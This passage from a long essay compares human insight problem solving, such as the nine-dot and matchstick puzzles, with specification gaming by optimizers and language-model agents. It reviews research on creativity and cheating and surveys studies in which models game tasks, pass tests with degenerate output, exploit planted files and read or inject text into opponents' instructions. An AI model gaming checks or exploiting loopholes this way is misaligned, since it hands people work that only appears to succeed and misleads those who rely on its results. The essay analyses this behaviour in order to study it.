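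The agent's statement supports calling it creative on Gaut's account but counts against it on Campbell's. The agent knew the empty list would pass before it acted, so its choice was hardly blind, whereas GenProg had to try the list to find out. Paul and Stokes mention a related condition from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who thinks a creative process must be partly independent of the creator's intentions and prior knowledge. The agent could meet these conditions only earlier, when it first thought of using an empty list, and not even then if it had simply remembered the trick from its training text.

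## Dropping unstated assumptions in human insight and in optimizers

Campbell's theory that people generate ideas blindly and keep the ones that work does not explain why people can take so long to think of a simple idea. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson thinks people often get stuck because they assume rules that the problem does not contain, and get unstuck by dropping those rules. An optimizer that finds a loophole also breaks a rule that somebody assumed, so exploits can look a lot like human insights.

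Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) set out and tested the theory in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*. Past experience shapes how a person first represents a problem, which affects the solutions they consider. If none of these works, the person reaches an *impasse* and no longer knows what to try. One way out is *constraint relaxation*, dropping an assumption wrongly imposed on the problem. For example, people normally try to open a door without damaging it, but someone who must get through a locked door in an emergency may do better to look for an axe than for a key. Knoblich and colleagues see constraint relaxation as one of the mind's responses to repeated failure, and do not claim that it is deliberate.

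### The nine-dot problem

The best-known example is a puzzle with nine dots in a three-by-three square. The task is to draw four straight lines through all the dots without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Typically fewer than 5% of people solve it in ten minutes, according to Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*. One solution is:

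1. Start at the top left dot and draw down the left column, stopping one space below the bottom dot.
2. Draw diagonally up to the right, through the middle dots of the bottom row and the right column, stopping one space to the right of the top row.
3. Draw left along the top row, back to the top left dot.
4. Draw diagonally down through the centre dot to the bottom right dot.

The first two lines end outside the square. Gestalt psychologists said the problem is hard because people see the dots as a square and are reluctant to cross its boundary. In Ohlsson's terms, people have added a constraint, since the instructions don't require them to stay inside.

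### Matchstick arithmetic

Knoblich and colleagues designed a family of puzzles to test whether some constraints are harder to drop than others, which a single puzzle cannot show. Each puzzle is a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver must make it true by moving one stick and may not discard any.

Knoblich and colleagues think people bring three constraints from ordinary arithmetic. Under the *value constraint*, you cannot change a number without compensating for it elsewhere. The *operator constraint* is the same rule for the plus, minus and equals signs. Under the *tautology constraint*, an equation should describe a calculation, such as X = Y + Z, and not just state that X = X. They predicted that a constraint is harder to relax if dropping it changes more of how the solver sees the equation. Accepting a tautology should therefore be harder than changing a number,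 because it changes the form of the whole equation and not just one part of it.

They also expected *chunks*, patterns that people see as units, to cause difficulty. VII is a loose chunk because its parts, V, I and I, are themselves numerals. X is a tight chunk because its two slanted sticks mean nothing separately.

In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg attempted two sets of puzzles, with five minutes for each puzzle. The table gives an example of each type and the median times for both sets. Unsolved puzzles counted as 300 seconds.

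| Type | Puzzle | Solution | Source of difficulty | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Value constraint | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | Value and operator constraints | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | Operator and tautology constraints | 300 s | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Value constraint and a tight chunk | 140 s | 42 s |

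The order was as predicted, and at least half the students failed to solve type C in the first set. In the second set, the differences between types largely disappeared. Knoblich and colleagues infer that once people relax a constraint, it stays relaxed. But the experimenters told students the answer to any puzzle they failed, so the students had not always relaxed the constraint on their own.

Another experiment isolated the tautology constraint by reversing the puzzle. Some participants started from a tautological form, such as VI = III = III, and had to turn one equals sign into a plus. This is the type C move in reverse, but it produces a familiar kind of equation. All 16 people given the reversed version solved it, compared with 61% of the 18 given the ordinary one. Type D puzzles, which are hard for a different reason, were about equally difficult in both forms (69% and 61%). This is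 good evidence that the assumption about equations, rather than the fiddliness of rotating a match, made type C puzzles difficult.

Knoblich and colleagues accept variation and selection as a general description of problem solving. But they object that it does not predict which solution people will take longest to try, unless someone adds an account of the order in which ideas come to mind.

### Why dropping one assumption may not be enough

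The nine-dot problem fits the theory less neatly. Ormerod and colleagues describe experiments from 1981 in which Weisberg and Alba told people to draw lines outside the square, but the hint did not help much. Participants did draw lines outside the square and often still failed, which counts against the defence that a spoken instruction cannot undo a habit of perception. In later work, 40 people who said they had solved the puzzle before tried it again. Sixteen failed in two 30-second attempts, though 13 of them went outside the dots.

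In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed that the difficulty comes from how people search. People accept a line if it seems to make enough progress, which they judge by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{dots remaining}}{\text{lines remaining}}.$$

At the start the criterion is 9/4, or 2.25 dots per line, so a line through three dots meets it. Suppose someone draws along the top row, down the right column and back along the bottom row. These lines cross off three, two and two new dots, which meets the criterion each time, but the last line can reach only one of the two remaining dots. The first three lines of the correct solution also cross off three, two and two dots, so counting dots gives no reason to prefer them until the last line.

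On this theory, people look for new kinds of move only when they can no longer make satisfactory progress, so failing sooner should help. Ormerod and colleagues tested this with a version that allows only three lines. The ratio of dots to lines is then 3 from the beginning, but a second line that stays inside the square can cross off only two new dots. As predicted, more people solved the three-line version (24 of 69, or 35%) than the four-line version (9 of 67, or 13%).

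Ormerod and colleagues argue that constraint relaxation predicts the opposite, because the three-line solution needs even stranger lines, with very sharp turns in empty space. Perhaps having three lines makes people see three rows of dots instead of a square, which would weaken the constraint. But in every version, most attempts stayed inside the square of dots.

The three-line solution also depends on a loophole. If the dots were points with no width, a straight line could pass through at most three of them. To cover all nine, three lines would have to follow the three rows or the three columns, which are parallel and never meet. Printed dots have width, so slightly slanted lines can pass through three dots each and meet far outside the square. Someone who thought of the dots as points might call this cheating.

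Both theories can be partly right. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) gave people type C puzzles with small or large numbers. Only 4 of 32 people solved the one with small numbers, but 21 of 34 solved one containing LI (51), where the imbalance between the two sides drew attention to the right place. Reversed puzzles were still easier, and 23 of 32 and 28 of 35 people solved them. Ohlsson himself came to favour a combined explanation of the nine-dot problem. *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, by Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, attributes its difficulty to an interaction between perception, knowledge and the process of solving it. *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, by Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), also combines search with a change of representation.

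The ranking of the matchstick puzzles has held up well. Spiridonov, Erofeeva and colleagues (2026), in *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra*, gave 266 students one puzzle of each type across nine conditions, including photographs, real sticks and virtual reality. In every condition, type C was the hardest, solved by 35% to 67% of students, and type A was the easiest, though it tied with type D in one. They were mainly testing an earlier claim that handling the sticks makes the puzzles much easier, and they did not reproduce that effect.

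### What an exploit has in common with an insight

An exploit looks like an insight because it violates a constraint that the observer had assumed. Popov and colleagues assumed that a raised block must be in the arm's grip, much as puzzle solvers assume that an equation must describe a calculation. In both cases the solution is simple once you see it, and people may wonder how they missed it.

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle's theory suggests a second resemblance, because it holds that people choose whichever move seems to make the most progress, and an optimizer does roughly the same. The arm that held on to its block and never stacked it was stuck much as people get stuck on the nine dots, because letting go would at first have reduced its reward. An evolutionary algorithm that scored candidates by the number of dots crossed off would have the same trouble as a person, since the right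 path scores no better than the wrong one for the first three lines. To the extent that insight problems are hard because of search, people and optimizers share a difficulty.

### Overcoming a bias that was never there

The resemblance is weaker for constraint relaxation itself. GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, but it never represented the rule that a sorting program should return the numbers it receives, so it had no constraint to relax. The programmers held that rule, and if anyone relaxed it, they did when they saw how the program had passed its tests.

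Knoblich and colleagues' second set of puzzles suggests a way to check this, because someone who has relaxed a constraint should find similar problems easier. GenProg would fail this check because it starts each repair afresh. An agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps its policy, so it may flip the next block sooner. But a higher probability of flipping blocks is not evidence that the agent once believed blocks had to be held.

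Demke and Ventura, in *Overcoming Algorithmic Bias as a Measure of Computational Creativity*, make this difference central to creativity. In one of their puzzles, 8809 = 6, 7856 = 3 and 1234 = 1, and the task is to find what 6666 equals. The answer is 4, because each number is how many holes the digits have. Mathematicians tend to look for arithmetic and miss this, while a young child is more likely to see it. The mathematicians might call the child creative, but Demke and Ventura point out that the child had no mathematical habit to overcome. On their view, the child's answer can be valuable, and can challenge the mathematicians' bias, without coming from a creative process. The same reasoning applies to GenProg, which also had no such habit to overcome.

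They turn this into a test for programs, using Ritchie's version of the Creative Systems Framework. The program must choose among search strategies and give each a value from 0 to 1 for how promising it seems. A strategy is *inspired* if it would find a good enough solution in the time available, and *uninspired* if it would not. Let $v_{\text{ins}}(t)$ and $v_{\text{un}}(t)$ be the values that the program gives at time $t$ to its favourite strategy of each sort. It overcomes a bias if, for some margin β and some earlier time $t_0$:

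1. $v_{\text{un}}(t_0) - v_{\text{ins}}(t_0) > \beta$, so it clearly prefers a strategy that will not work
2. $v_{\text{ins}}(t) - v_{\text{un}}(t) > \beta$, so it later clearly prefers one that will
3. it finds a good enough solution at time $t$.

For example, a program working on the nine-dot puzzle, with β set at 0.3, might first give 0.8 to keeping its lines inside the square and 0.2 to going outside. After several failures, the values change to 0.3 and 0.7, and it finds the solution. The program has overcome a bias because it first preferred the wrong strategy by 0.6 and then the right one by 0.4, and both margins exceed β. The second condition excludes a program that finds the answer by luck without learning which strategy is better.

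GenProg rates candidate programs, not strategies, so it fails the first condition. Demke and Ventura think many reinforcement-learning systems fail as well. If a system changes its strategy only to raise the same reward that it uses to judge solutions, they treat its two levels of search as one and call the system *pseudo-transformational*. Systems with an additional internal reward, such as one for exploring, might qualify. Popov and colleagues' agent learned from the task's reward, so it probably would not. This standard is much stricter than Lahikainen and colleagues' treatment of transitions, which counted that agent's learning as transformational.

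A solver can pass this test only by first making a wrong assumption. Suppose one person solves the nine-dot problem after a long struggle and another solves it immediately because they never saw the square as a boundary. Only the first has overcome a bias, but most people would probably consider the second at least as creative. Demke and Ventura nevertheless hold that overcoming bias is necessary for the creative process, though they do not claim that it is sufficient. The test seems to me more plausible for insight than for creativity in general, since Boden counts much creative work as exploration that requires no such change of mind.

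Luke and Cronin ask whether a computer could identify when a person is stuck and suggest another way to frame the problem. Exploits sometimes provide a new framing by accident. The overflow in Feldt's simulator, for example, led him to a new way of testing software, although the algorithm had never been limited by his way of thinking.

### Which assumptions a solver may drop

People solve an insight puzzle by dropping a mistaken assumption, as the puzzle's setter wants them to. In specification gaming, the optimizer drops an assumption that the designer usually wants kept but has failed to write down.

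In *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?*, Macchi, Inglese and Caravona (2026) describe insight problems as misunderstandings between the experimenter and the participant. They gave students the puzzle I = II + II, which requires taking a stick from the plus sign. Of the 30 students shown a stylised drawing, 14 solved it, compared with 23 of the 29 shown a photograph of real matches, in which one stick of the plus sign visibly lay across the other. The photograph corrected the impression that the sign could not be taken apart. Hoang's chess test may have involved a similar misunderstanding, since the agent stopped using the engine in the five runs where the prompt defined "ability".

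Six of the students who saw the drawing found another answer by moving a stick to turn the equals sign into ≠. The instructions asked them to move one stick so that the problem was arithmetically correct, and a statement such as I ≠ II + I is correct. Macchi and colleagues marked the answer wrong because it was too generic. Knoblich and colleagues had likewise said that each of their puzzles has a unique solution, which is true only if ≠ is not allowed. The six students arguably found an exploit in a test of insight by dropping an assumption that the experimenters wanted to keep.

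Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, offer a useful way to describe the difference. They separate a task's fixed requirements, *H*, from the rules or assumptions that a solver may change, *R*. The permitted solutions to a problem *P* are

$$\mathcal{S}(P,H,R) = \{s \mid s \text{ addresses } P \text{ and satisfies } H \text{ and } R\}.$$

Transformational reasoning replaces *R* with a new set of rules, *R′*, but keeps *H*. The table applies this distinction to cases that Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani do not discuss.

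| Solution | Assumption it ignores | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines through nine dots | Lines stay inside the square | Changeable |
| The ≠ answer | The result must be an equation | Fixed for the experimenters, but unstated |
| Elbow walk | A robot needs its feet to walk | Changeable, since the team asked for a gait without foot contact |
| Empty list | A sorting program returns the numbers it receives | Fixed, but missing from the tests |

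A person can often guess which assumptions are fixed, though the six students either guessed wrong or did not mind breaking them. GenProg received only the tests, so it could not distinguish a mistaken assumption from a requirement that someone forgot to include.

### Whether language models have assumptions to drop

Language models learn from human writing, in which nearly every equation describes a calculation and nearly every sorting program returns the items it was given. A model may therefore assign III = III = III a low probability for much the same reason that a student finds it an unlikely answer. In Ohlsson's theory, people's constraints also come from past experience and make some solutions unlikely to come to mind. If a low learned probability can act as such a constraint, a language model has one to relax, and its exploits could resemble insights more closely than GenProg's do.

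Suppose an agent repeatedly fails to repair a sorting program, then concludes that returning an empty list is a better strategy because the tests check only that the output is in order. The agent could meet all three of Demke and Ventura's conditions if a good solution is one that passes the tests. But if the program has to work, the empty list is an uninspired strategy, and the agent has only replaced one failing strategy with another. So even a test based on overcoming bias needs someone to say which solutions are good.

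The nine-dot problem would be a poor test of whether a model can drop an unstated assumption, because its solution is so widely known. Demke and Ventura distinguish creativity from proficiency, and a solver who remembers the answer has no bias to overcome. Knoblich and colleagues' reversed puzzles suggest a better design. Researchers could invent pairs of unfamiliar puzzles that need the same move, where the move breaks a common assumption in only one of each pair. A model that did much worse on that one would show something like a human constraint. If a single example then removed the difference, the model would also resemble people in how it got past the constraint.

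Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's method asks a model to change assumptions deliberately. In the transformational version, the model proposes new rules, keeps only those that preserve the task and its core difficulty, and looks for solutions under them. They tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, on three open-ended tasks. The transformational version did best of the methods compared on two of them, designing traffic control for a one-lane bridge and designing an electricity tariff that reduces peak demand. A version that borrows ideas from other fields compared most favorably with the other methods on the third task, bringing social groups together.

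Changing the rules was less useful in a more constrained setting. On 100 tasks that required scientific hypotheses, with the smaller model Qwen3-14B, the version that keeps the rules fixed won 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons. The next-best method won 25.5%.

The open-ended tests used only ten attempts per method on each task. Because the researchers instructed the model to change a rule, the tests are evidence that a model can relax an assumption when told to, but not that it can do so after an impasse. The model also sometimes proposed a promising rule change but did not work its consequences into the final hypothesis, like the people who drew lines outside the square and still could not connect the dots. Making the model reason explicitly about those consequences substantially improved such cases.

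## Evidence on creativity and rule-breaking in people

The students who turned an equals sign into ≠ may have misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. But people also break rules they understand, and psychologists have studied whether creative people do so more often. If they do, exploits might be a normal side effect of creative ability in both machines and people. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on cheating for small sums of money, and a journal has retracted one of the best-known papers.

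### Malevolent creativity

Like Livingston's imaginary torturer, some real people put original ideas to bad use. Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008) argue in *Malevolent Creativity* that those who want to harm others can be creative too, although people traditionally expect creativity to do good. Their main examples are terrorism and crime. Malevolent creativity requires deliberate harm. The chemists who developed CFCs wanted a safe refrigerant and did not know that the gases would damage the ozone layer, so their work was creative and harmful but not malevolent.

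A creative crime need not be malevolent either. Cropley and Cropley define crime in *Creativity and Crime* as deliberately breaking the law for one's own purposes, usually without considering the consequences for others and only sometimes out of malice. An embezzler who invents a new way to hide money may not want to harm anyone.

Researchers measure malevolent creativity with questionnaires and tasks. The questionnaires ask how often people think up new ways to trick others or take revenge on them. Some tasks describe an unfair situation and ask for as many original ways of getting revenge as possible. In *The Dark Triad traits and individual differences in self-reported and other-rated creativity*, Jonason, Abboud and colleagues used a more neutral task, in which 402 people listed uses for objects. Four judges scored the answers for creativity and harmfulness, so proposing a harmless object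 as a weapon would raise the harm score.

*Generating evaluating endorsing and implementing malevolent creativity* distinguishes having a harmful idea from carrying it out, since a crime novelist could do very well on a revenge task without ever hurting anyone. It also discusses how researchers might study the steps between the two.

### Whether creative people cheat more

Gino and Ariely (2012), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*, studied ordinary dishonesty. They proposed that creative people cheat more because they are better at justifying it to themselves. Most people want to profit from cheating and still think of themselves as honest, and someone who can invent plenty of excuses can do both.

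In the first experiment, 97 students answered three questionnaires about their own creativity. They picked adjectives that described them, rated their style of thinking, and reported how often they had done 77 creative things, such as painting an original picture. A week later they did three tasks that gave them a chance to cheat:

- *Grids.* They had five minutes to find pairs of numbers that add up to 10 in 20 grids. They then put their worksheets in a recycling box and reported their own scores, for 25 cents a grid. The researchers had secretly made the worksheets traceable.
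- *Quiz.* They copied their answers to a general knowledge quiz onto a sheet that already showed the correct answers faintly, supposedly because of a photocopying mistake.
- *Dots.* They saw a square full of dots for one second and said which half contained more. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and 0.5 cents for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct.

The table shows how strongly each questionnaire correlated with cheating on each task. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

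| Measure of creativity | Grids | Quiz | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Style of thinking | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Creative activities | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When Gino and Ariely combined the measures, a student one standard deviation above average in creativity was about half a standard deviation above average in cheating. Intelligence made no significant difference.

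All three questionnaires depend on what people say about themselves. A student who exaggerates how many grids they solved may also exaggerate how many pictures they have painted, and that alone could produce a correlation.

The second experiment avoids this problem because Gino and Ariely randomly assigned 111 students to two groups. Both groups unscrambled 20 sentences, but 12 of one group's sentences contained words such as "original" and "ingenious". In that group, 49% of students later overstated their scores on the grids, compared with 27% in the other group. The average overstatement was 2.7 grids in the first group and 1.1 in the second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

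The creativity words also seemed to help with an insight problem. The students had to attach a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks, and the solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. About 47% of the first group solved it, compared with 27% of the second. That is a large difference to get from twelve sentences, and psychologists have often failed to replicate other experiments that try to change behaviour by exposing people to particular words.

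Another experiment tested the explanation about excuses. Each of 145 people rolled a die in private and earned a dollar for every point they reported. Some rolled once. The others rolled several times but had to report the first roll. The extra rolls give a liar an excuse, because one of them may have come up higher. The creativity words clearly raised the reports of people who rolled once, but did not significantly raise those of people who rolled repeatedly. Gino and Ariely infer that creative thinking supplies the excuses that extra rolls would otherwise provide. But the difference between the two effects was only just significant (p = 0.046), and people who already report high numbers have less room to exaggerate.

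Gino and Ariely's paper has apparently not been retracted, and Harvard's repository still offers it under its original title. However, journals have retracted other papers by each of them. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) describes the latest case, a 2002 study of deadlines. Ariely has said that the study's data cannot be trusted and that it is unclear how this happened. The grid task comes from a 2008 paper that Ariely co-wrote. In 2024, the journal that published that paper issued an expression of concern about whether the results replicate. This history is a good reason to give more weight to tests by other researchers, although it doesn't show that the data on creativity are wrong.

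### The retracted claim that cheating makes people creative

In 2014 Francesca Gino and Scott Wiltermuth claimed the reverse, that cheating makes people more creative afterwards. The Economist's *Mwahahaha…* describes an experiment in which 153 volunteers added up numbers for cash and could cheat with no apparent risk. If the claim were true, breaking one rule might help people ignore other rules, including the unstated assumptions that make insight problems hard.

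*Psychological Science* published the retraction notice for "Evil Genius?" in Volume 34, Issue 8 (2023). Harvard had requested the retraction after an investigation. According to *The Harvard Crimson*, Harvard described a different study as "invalid due to alteration of the data that affects the significance of the findings" in a request to another journal, and used similar wording in its request to *Psychological Science*.

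The researchers Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada and sign it with their first names, had taken their concerns to Harvard. *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) explains what they found in the paper's fourth study, in which 178 people online had a chance to lie for money in a virtual coin toss, then spent a minute listing creative uses for a newspaper. The 43 who cheated listed 8.3 uses on average, and the 135 who did not cheat listed 6.5.

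The rows of the data file were almost perfectly sorted, first by whether the person had cheated and then by the number of uses. All the non-cheaters were in order, but 13 of the cheaters were not. One of these rows listed 13 uses, although its position implied 4 or 5. Uri and colleagues believe that someone sorted the file and then changed these numbers by hand.

They replaced each suspicious number with one that fitted its position. The cheaters' average fell to about 7, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The full range of the cheaters' scores also closely resembled that of the non-cheaters. To check whether this was a coincidence, they made the same changes to 13 randomly chosen cheaters and repeated this a million times. The two groups almost never became so similar.

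Harvard's investigators had access to an earlier version of the file. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), the bloggers summarise evidence that became public through Gino's lawsuit against them and the university. A forensic firm found that the two versions differed in some records of what people had reported about the coin toss. Cheaters did significantly better than others on a word-association test in the published data, but not in the earlier data. The exhibit does not analyse the newspaper task, so it supports the general suspicion of tampering but does not confirm the 13 changes.

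Gino denies the allegations, and the bloggers say that, to the best of their knowledge, none of her co-authors helped collect the data. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims in November 2026, without deciding whether she had committed misconduct. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of those claims and that Harvard's counterclaim is still pending. Whatever the courts decide, the retracted 2014 paper's data cannot support the claim that cheating increases creativity, so nobody should cite it as evidence. The retraction does not show that the claim is false.

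### What larger reviews found

Earlier findings on the link between creativity and unethical behaviour disagreed, so Storme, Celik and Myszkowski (2021) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Creativity and unethicality*. PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* reports that the 36 studies showed a positive relationship on average. Studies that relied on self-reported unethical behaviour tended to obscure the link, which makes sense if people who cheat are also reluctant to admit it. How creativity was measured made no difference. Too few studies had examined why the link exists for the meta-analysis to test the explanation about excuses.

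*In Bounds but Out of the Box* (2021), another meta-analysis from the same year, seems to point the other way. It combined 278 results from 23 articles and found that being more ethical was associated with being more creative. It mainly concerned organisations, and both findings could be true. For example, an honest workplace might help employees share unusual ideas, even if the most inventive employees are slightly more likely to pad their expenses. But a relationship that can change direction with the measures and the setting is a poor basis for a general law about creative minds.

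Other researchers have studied personality instead of behaviour. The "Dark Triad" consists of narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (marked by callousness and impulsiveness). Lebuda, Figura and Karwowski (2021), in *Creativity and the Dark Triad*, found average correlations with creativity of 0.15 for narcissism and 0.06 for Machiavellianism, and no significant link with psychopathy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 2% for narcissism and less than half a percent for Machiavellianism.

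Even these small figures may partly reflect boasting. Michels (2022), in *Relationships between the Dark Triad Personalities (Psychopathy, Narcissism, and Machiavellianism) and Creativity*, notes that the links were stronger when people rated their own creativity than when researchers tested it. People high in narcissism probably see themselves as creative, and may say so to win recognition. Self-reports can therefore make narcissists look more creative than they are, and can also make cheats look more honest.

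Later experiments on cheating have not settled the matter. Reis (2023), in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, retested the 2012 claim and rejected it. Shi and Xiao (2023), in *Effect of creativity on unethical behavior*, found in an experiment with 143 postgraduates that creativity increased "moral credential", the feeling that one's good qualities give one permission to behave badly, but this is at most one step towards actual misconduct. *The Gray Side of Creativity*, based on three studies, suggests that a creative personality matters mainly when the situation activates it, which might explain why some experiments find an effect and others do not.

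### Finding a loophole and deciding to use it

Suppose that creative people really do cheat a little more. To apply this to optimizers, we need to know which part of cheating creativity affects, because anyone who exploits a loophole must first find it and then use it:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{find}).$$

Imagine one person who notices 60% of loopholes and uses a tenth of those, and another who notices 10% and uses six tenths of those. Both exploit 6% of the loopholes they meet, but the first is much better at finding them and the second is much more willing to use them. (The numbers are invented.)

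The experiments on cheating mostly measure willingness to cheat. Gino and Ariely made the opportunities obvious, and writing down a higher score than you earned takes hardly any imagination. In the quiz, they practically gave students the answers. They mention that creativity might also help people find loopholes, as it does for inventive lawyers, but they explicitly did not study whether people cheated in more or less creative ways.

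Whether a simple optimizer exploits a loophole depends almost entirely on whether it finds one. GenProg kept whatever did best on its tests, with no separate decision about whether to take advantage of them. Finding the loophole is therefore the step that varies in GenProg, but the human experiments hold that step roughly constant, so even a perfectly reliable link between creativity and cheating would be little evidence about GenProg's search.

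The dot task shows the difference because it pays for the answer "right" and not for accuracy. A reinforcement-learning agent given the same amounts as rewards would probably learn to answer "right" every time, which earns the maximum of $10 over 200 squares. A dishonest student might do the same, but the student has heard the instructions and knows what the experimenter wants. In a pilot study, 46 people rated overstating performance on the three tasks as fairly unethical, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The agent receives only the rewards, so it has no rule to defy. It also has no picture of itself as honest, so a theory about excuses cannot explain its behaviour.

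Malevolent creativity does not fit such an agent either, because the agent does not intend to harm anyone. If its exploit does cause harm, the better comparison is with CFCs, whose harm was also unintended, although the chemists did intend to make a refrigerant.

Someone who thinks that exploits and good ideas come from the same ingenuity could accept all this and still expect creativity and rule-breaking to be connected. It is plausible that people and machines that search widely find more solutions of every kind, including ones that break the rules. Testing this requires studies that measure finding a rule-breaking solution separately from using it.

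Researchers could give people a task with several loopholes and mention none of them. They could ask participants to list every way of getting a high score, including ways they would refuse to use, and then let them do the task for money. This would measure participants' ability to find loopholes separately from their willingness to use them. Tests of creativity would be better than questionnaires because boasting would not affect them. If creative people listed more loopholes but used no larger a share of them, the result would be relevant to optimizers in a way that the existing experiments are not.

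A similar study of optimizers would use tasks that contain both a loophole and a good solution that nobody expects. Researchers could vary how widely each program searches, give every program the same number of attempts, and see whether the programs that find more of the good solutions also find more of the loopholes. A positive result would support the idea that the same ability helps with both. It still wouldn't show that the programs are dishonest, because a program that stops using a loophole after a rule is added to the objective is responding to a change in what scores well and hasn't learned to obey anyone.

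A system is more comparable to a person when it can represent a rule that is not part of its reward. A language-model agent can read an instruction not to alter the tests and mention it while deciding what to do, so it might find a loophole and not use it. Researchers would need to check that the instruction affects the agent's choice, as with its written reasoning, for example by permitting the action in some runs and forbidding it in others.

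## Whether creative problem solving can be separated from specification gaming

People who build optimizers would like one that finds moves such as Move 37 but leaves loopholes alone. Whether they can have one depends on how closely the two kinds of behaviour are connected. There are at least three views:

- *One capacity.* Creative problem solving and specification gaming are the same ability, so they rise and fall together.
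- *Shared search.* The same search finds both good solutions and loopholes, but a system also has some disposition to use loopholes or leave them, and this can change separately.
- *Independence.* The two are largely unrelated, so a system can be excellent at one and hopeless at the other.

The views make different predictions.

| | One capacity | Shared search | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction forbids exploits | Exploits fall only if unusual good solutions fall too | Exploits can fall alone | Exploits can fall alone |
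| A system searches better | Both rise | It finds more of both, but may not use the loopholes | Either can rise alone |
| Researchers compare many systems | Strong correlation | A correlation, weakened by differences in disposition | Little or no correlation |

Changing the instructions can therefore provide evidence against the one-capacity view, but to distinguish shared search from independence, researchers need to change how well a system searches. Language models suit both tests because researchers can give the same model different instructions, and developers sometimes publish versions of a model from before and after a stage of training.

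### What happens when the instructions change

The eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built range from customer service to coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
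| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Coding (an easy and a hard version) | Passing every test, although one test expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single response can't establish that a model is gaming, so the researchers compare two conditions. If a model withholds the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones (invented numbers), its gaming rate is the difference, 20%.

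xAI's Grok 4 gamed the settings most often, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often, and the OpenAI and Google models were in between. Most of these models date from 2025, so the differences between conditions now matter more than the rates.

When the researchers told the models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding ones. The researchers also offered the models a way out of the data entry and coding tasks, which nobody can complete properly. In data entry, permission to skip the missing task brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still gamed 7% of the time. Across all the impossible tasks, the way out greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models'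 rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found something similar in text-based games. They gave each model access to files alongside the game and planted exploits there, so software could detect when a model used one. In one-player games, a file might contain the answer, or the game's code might have a bug that permits illegal moves. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

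Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5) played three puzzles under three levels of instruction. The mildest told them to win, the next told them to follow the rules as well, and the strictest forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Exploit rates fell at each stricter level for all five models, but some exploits remained under the strictest instructions. Some prompts added pressure to win by telling the models that another model would replace them if they failed. This pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini exploited the games less with it than without it.

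Nobody retrained the models between these conditions, so their abilities stayed the same. If gaming a specification were simply what a capable problem solver does, a sentence in the prompt should not reduce it so much. This is good evidence against the strict one-capacity view. A defender could reply that the sentence temporarily suppresses the whole ability, which would predict that it also makes the model worse at finding unusual good solutions.

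Krakovna and colleagues remark that the same ingenuity underlies both creative problem solving and specification gaming. This claim holds up better against the evidence here than the strict view does, because they blame exploits on the specification, and a language model's instructions are part of its specification. Read this way, their position is close to shared search.

### Hard puzzles and hidden answers

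Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the three puzzles over five levels. They cut the number of guesses allowed in the word game Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and increased the number of random moves used to shuffle a sliding-tile puzzle from five to 50. In most models and games, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played each version only ten times, so the individual rates are uncertain. For example, three exploits in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. The general pattern is more reliable because it appears across several games and models.

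A harder puzzle makes the ordinary approach less likely to work, which gives a model more reason to try something else. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle think failure has the same effect on people attempting the nine-dot problem. Because the added difficulty does not make the model better at searching, exploit rates can rise without any change in creative ability.

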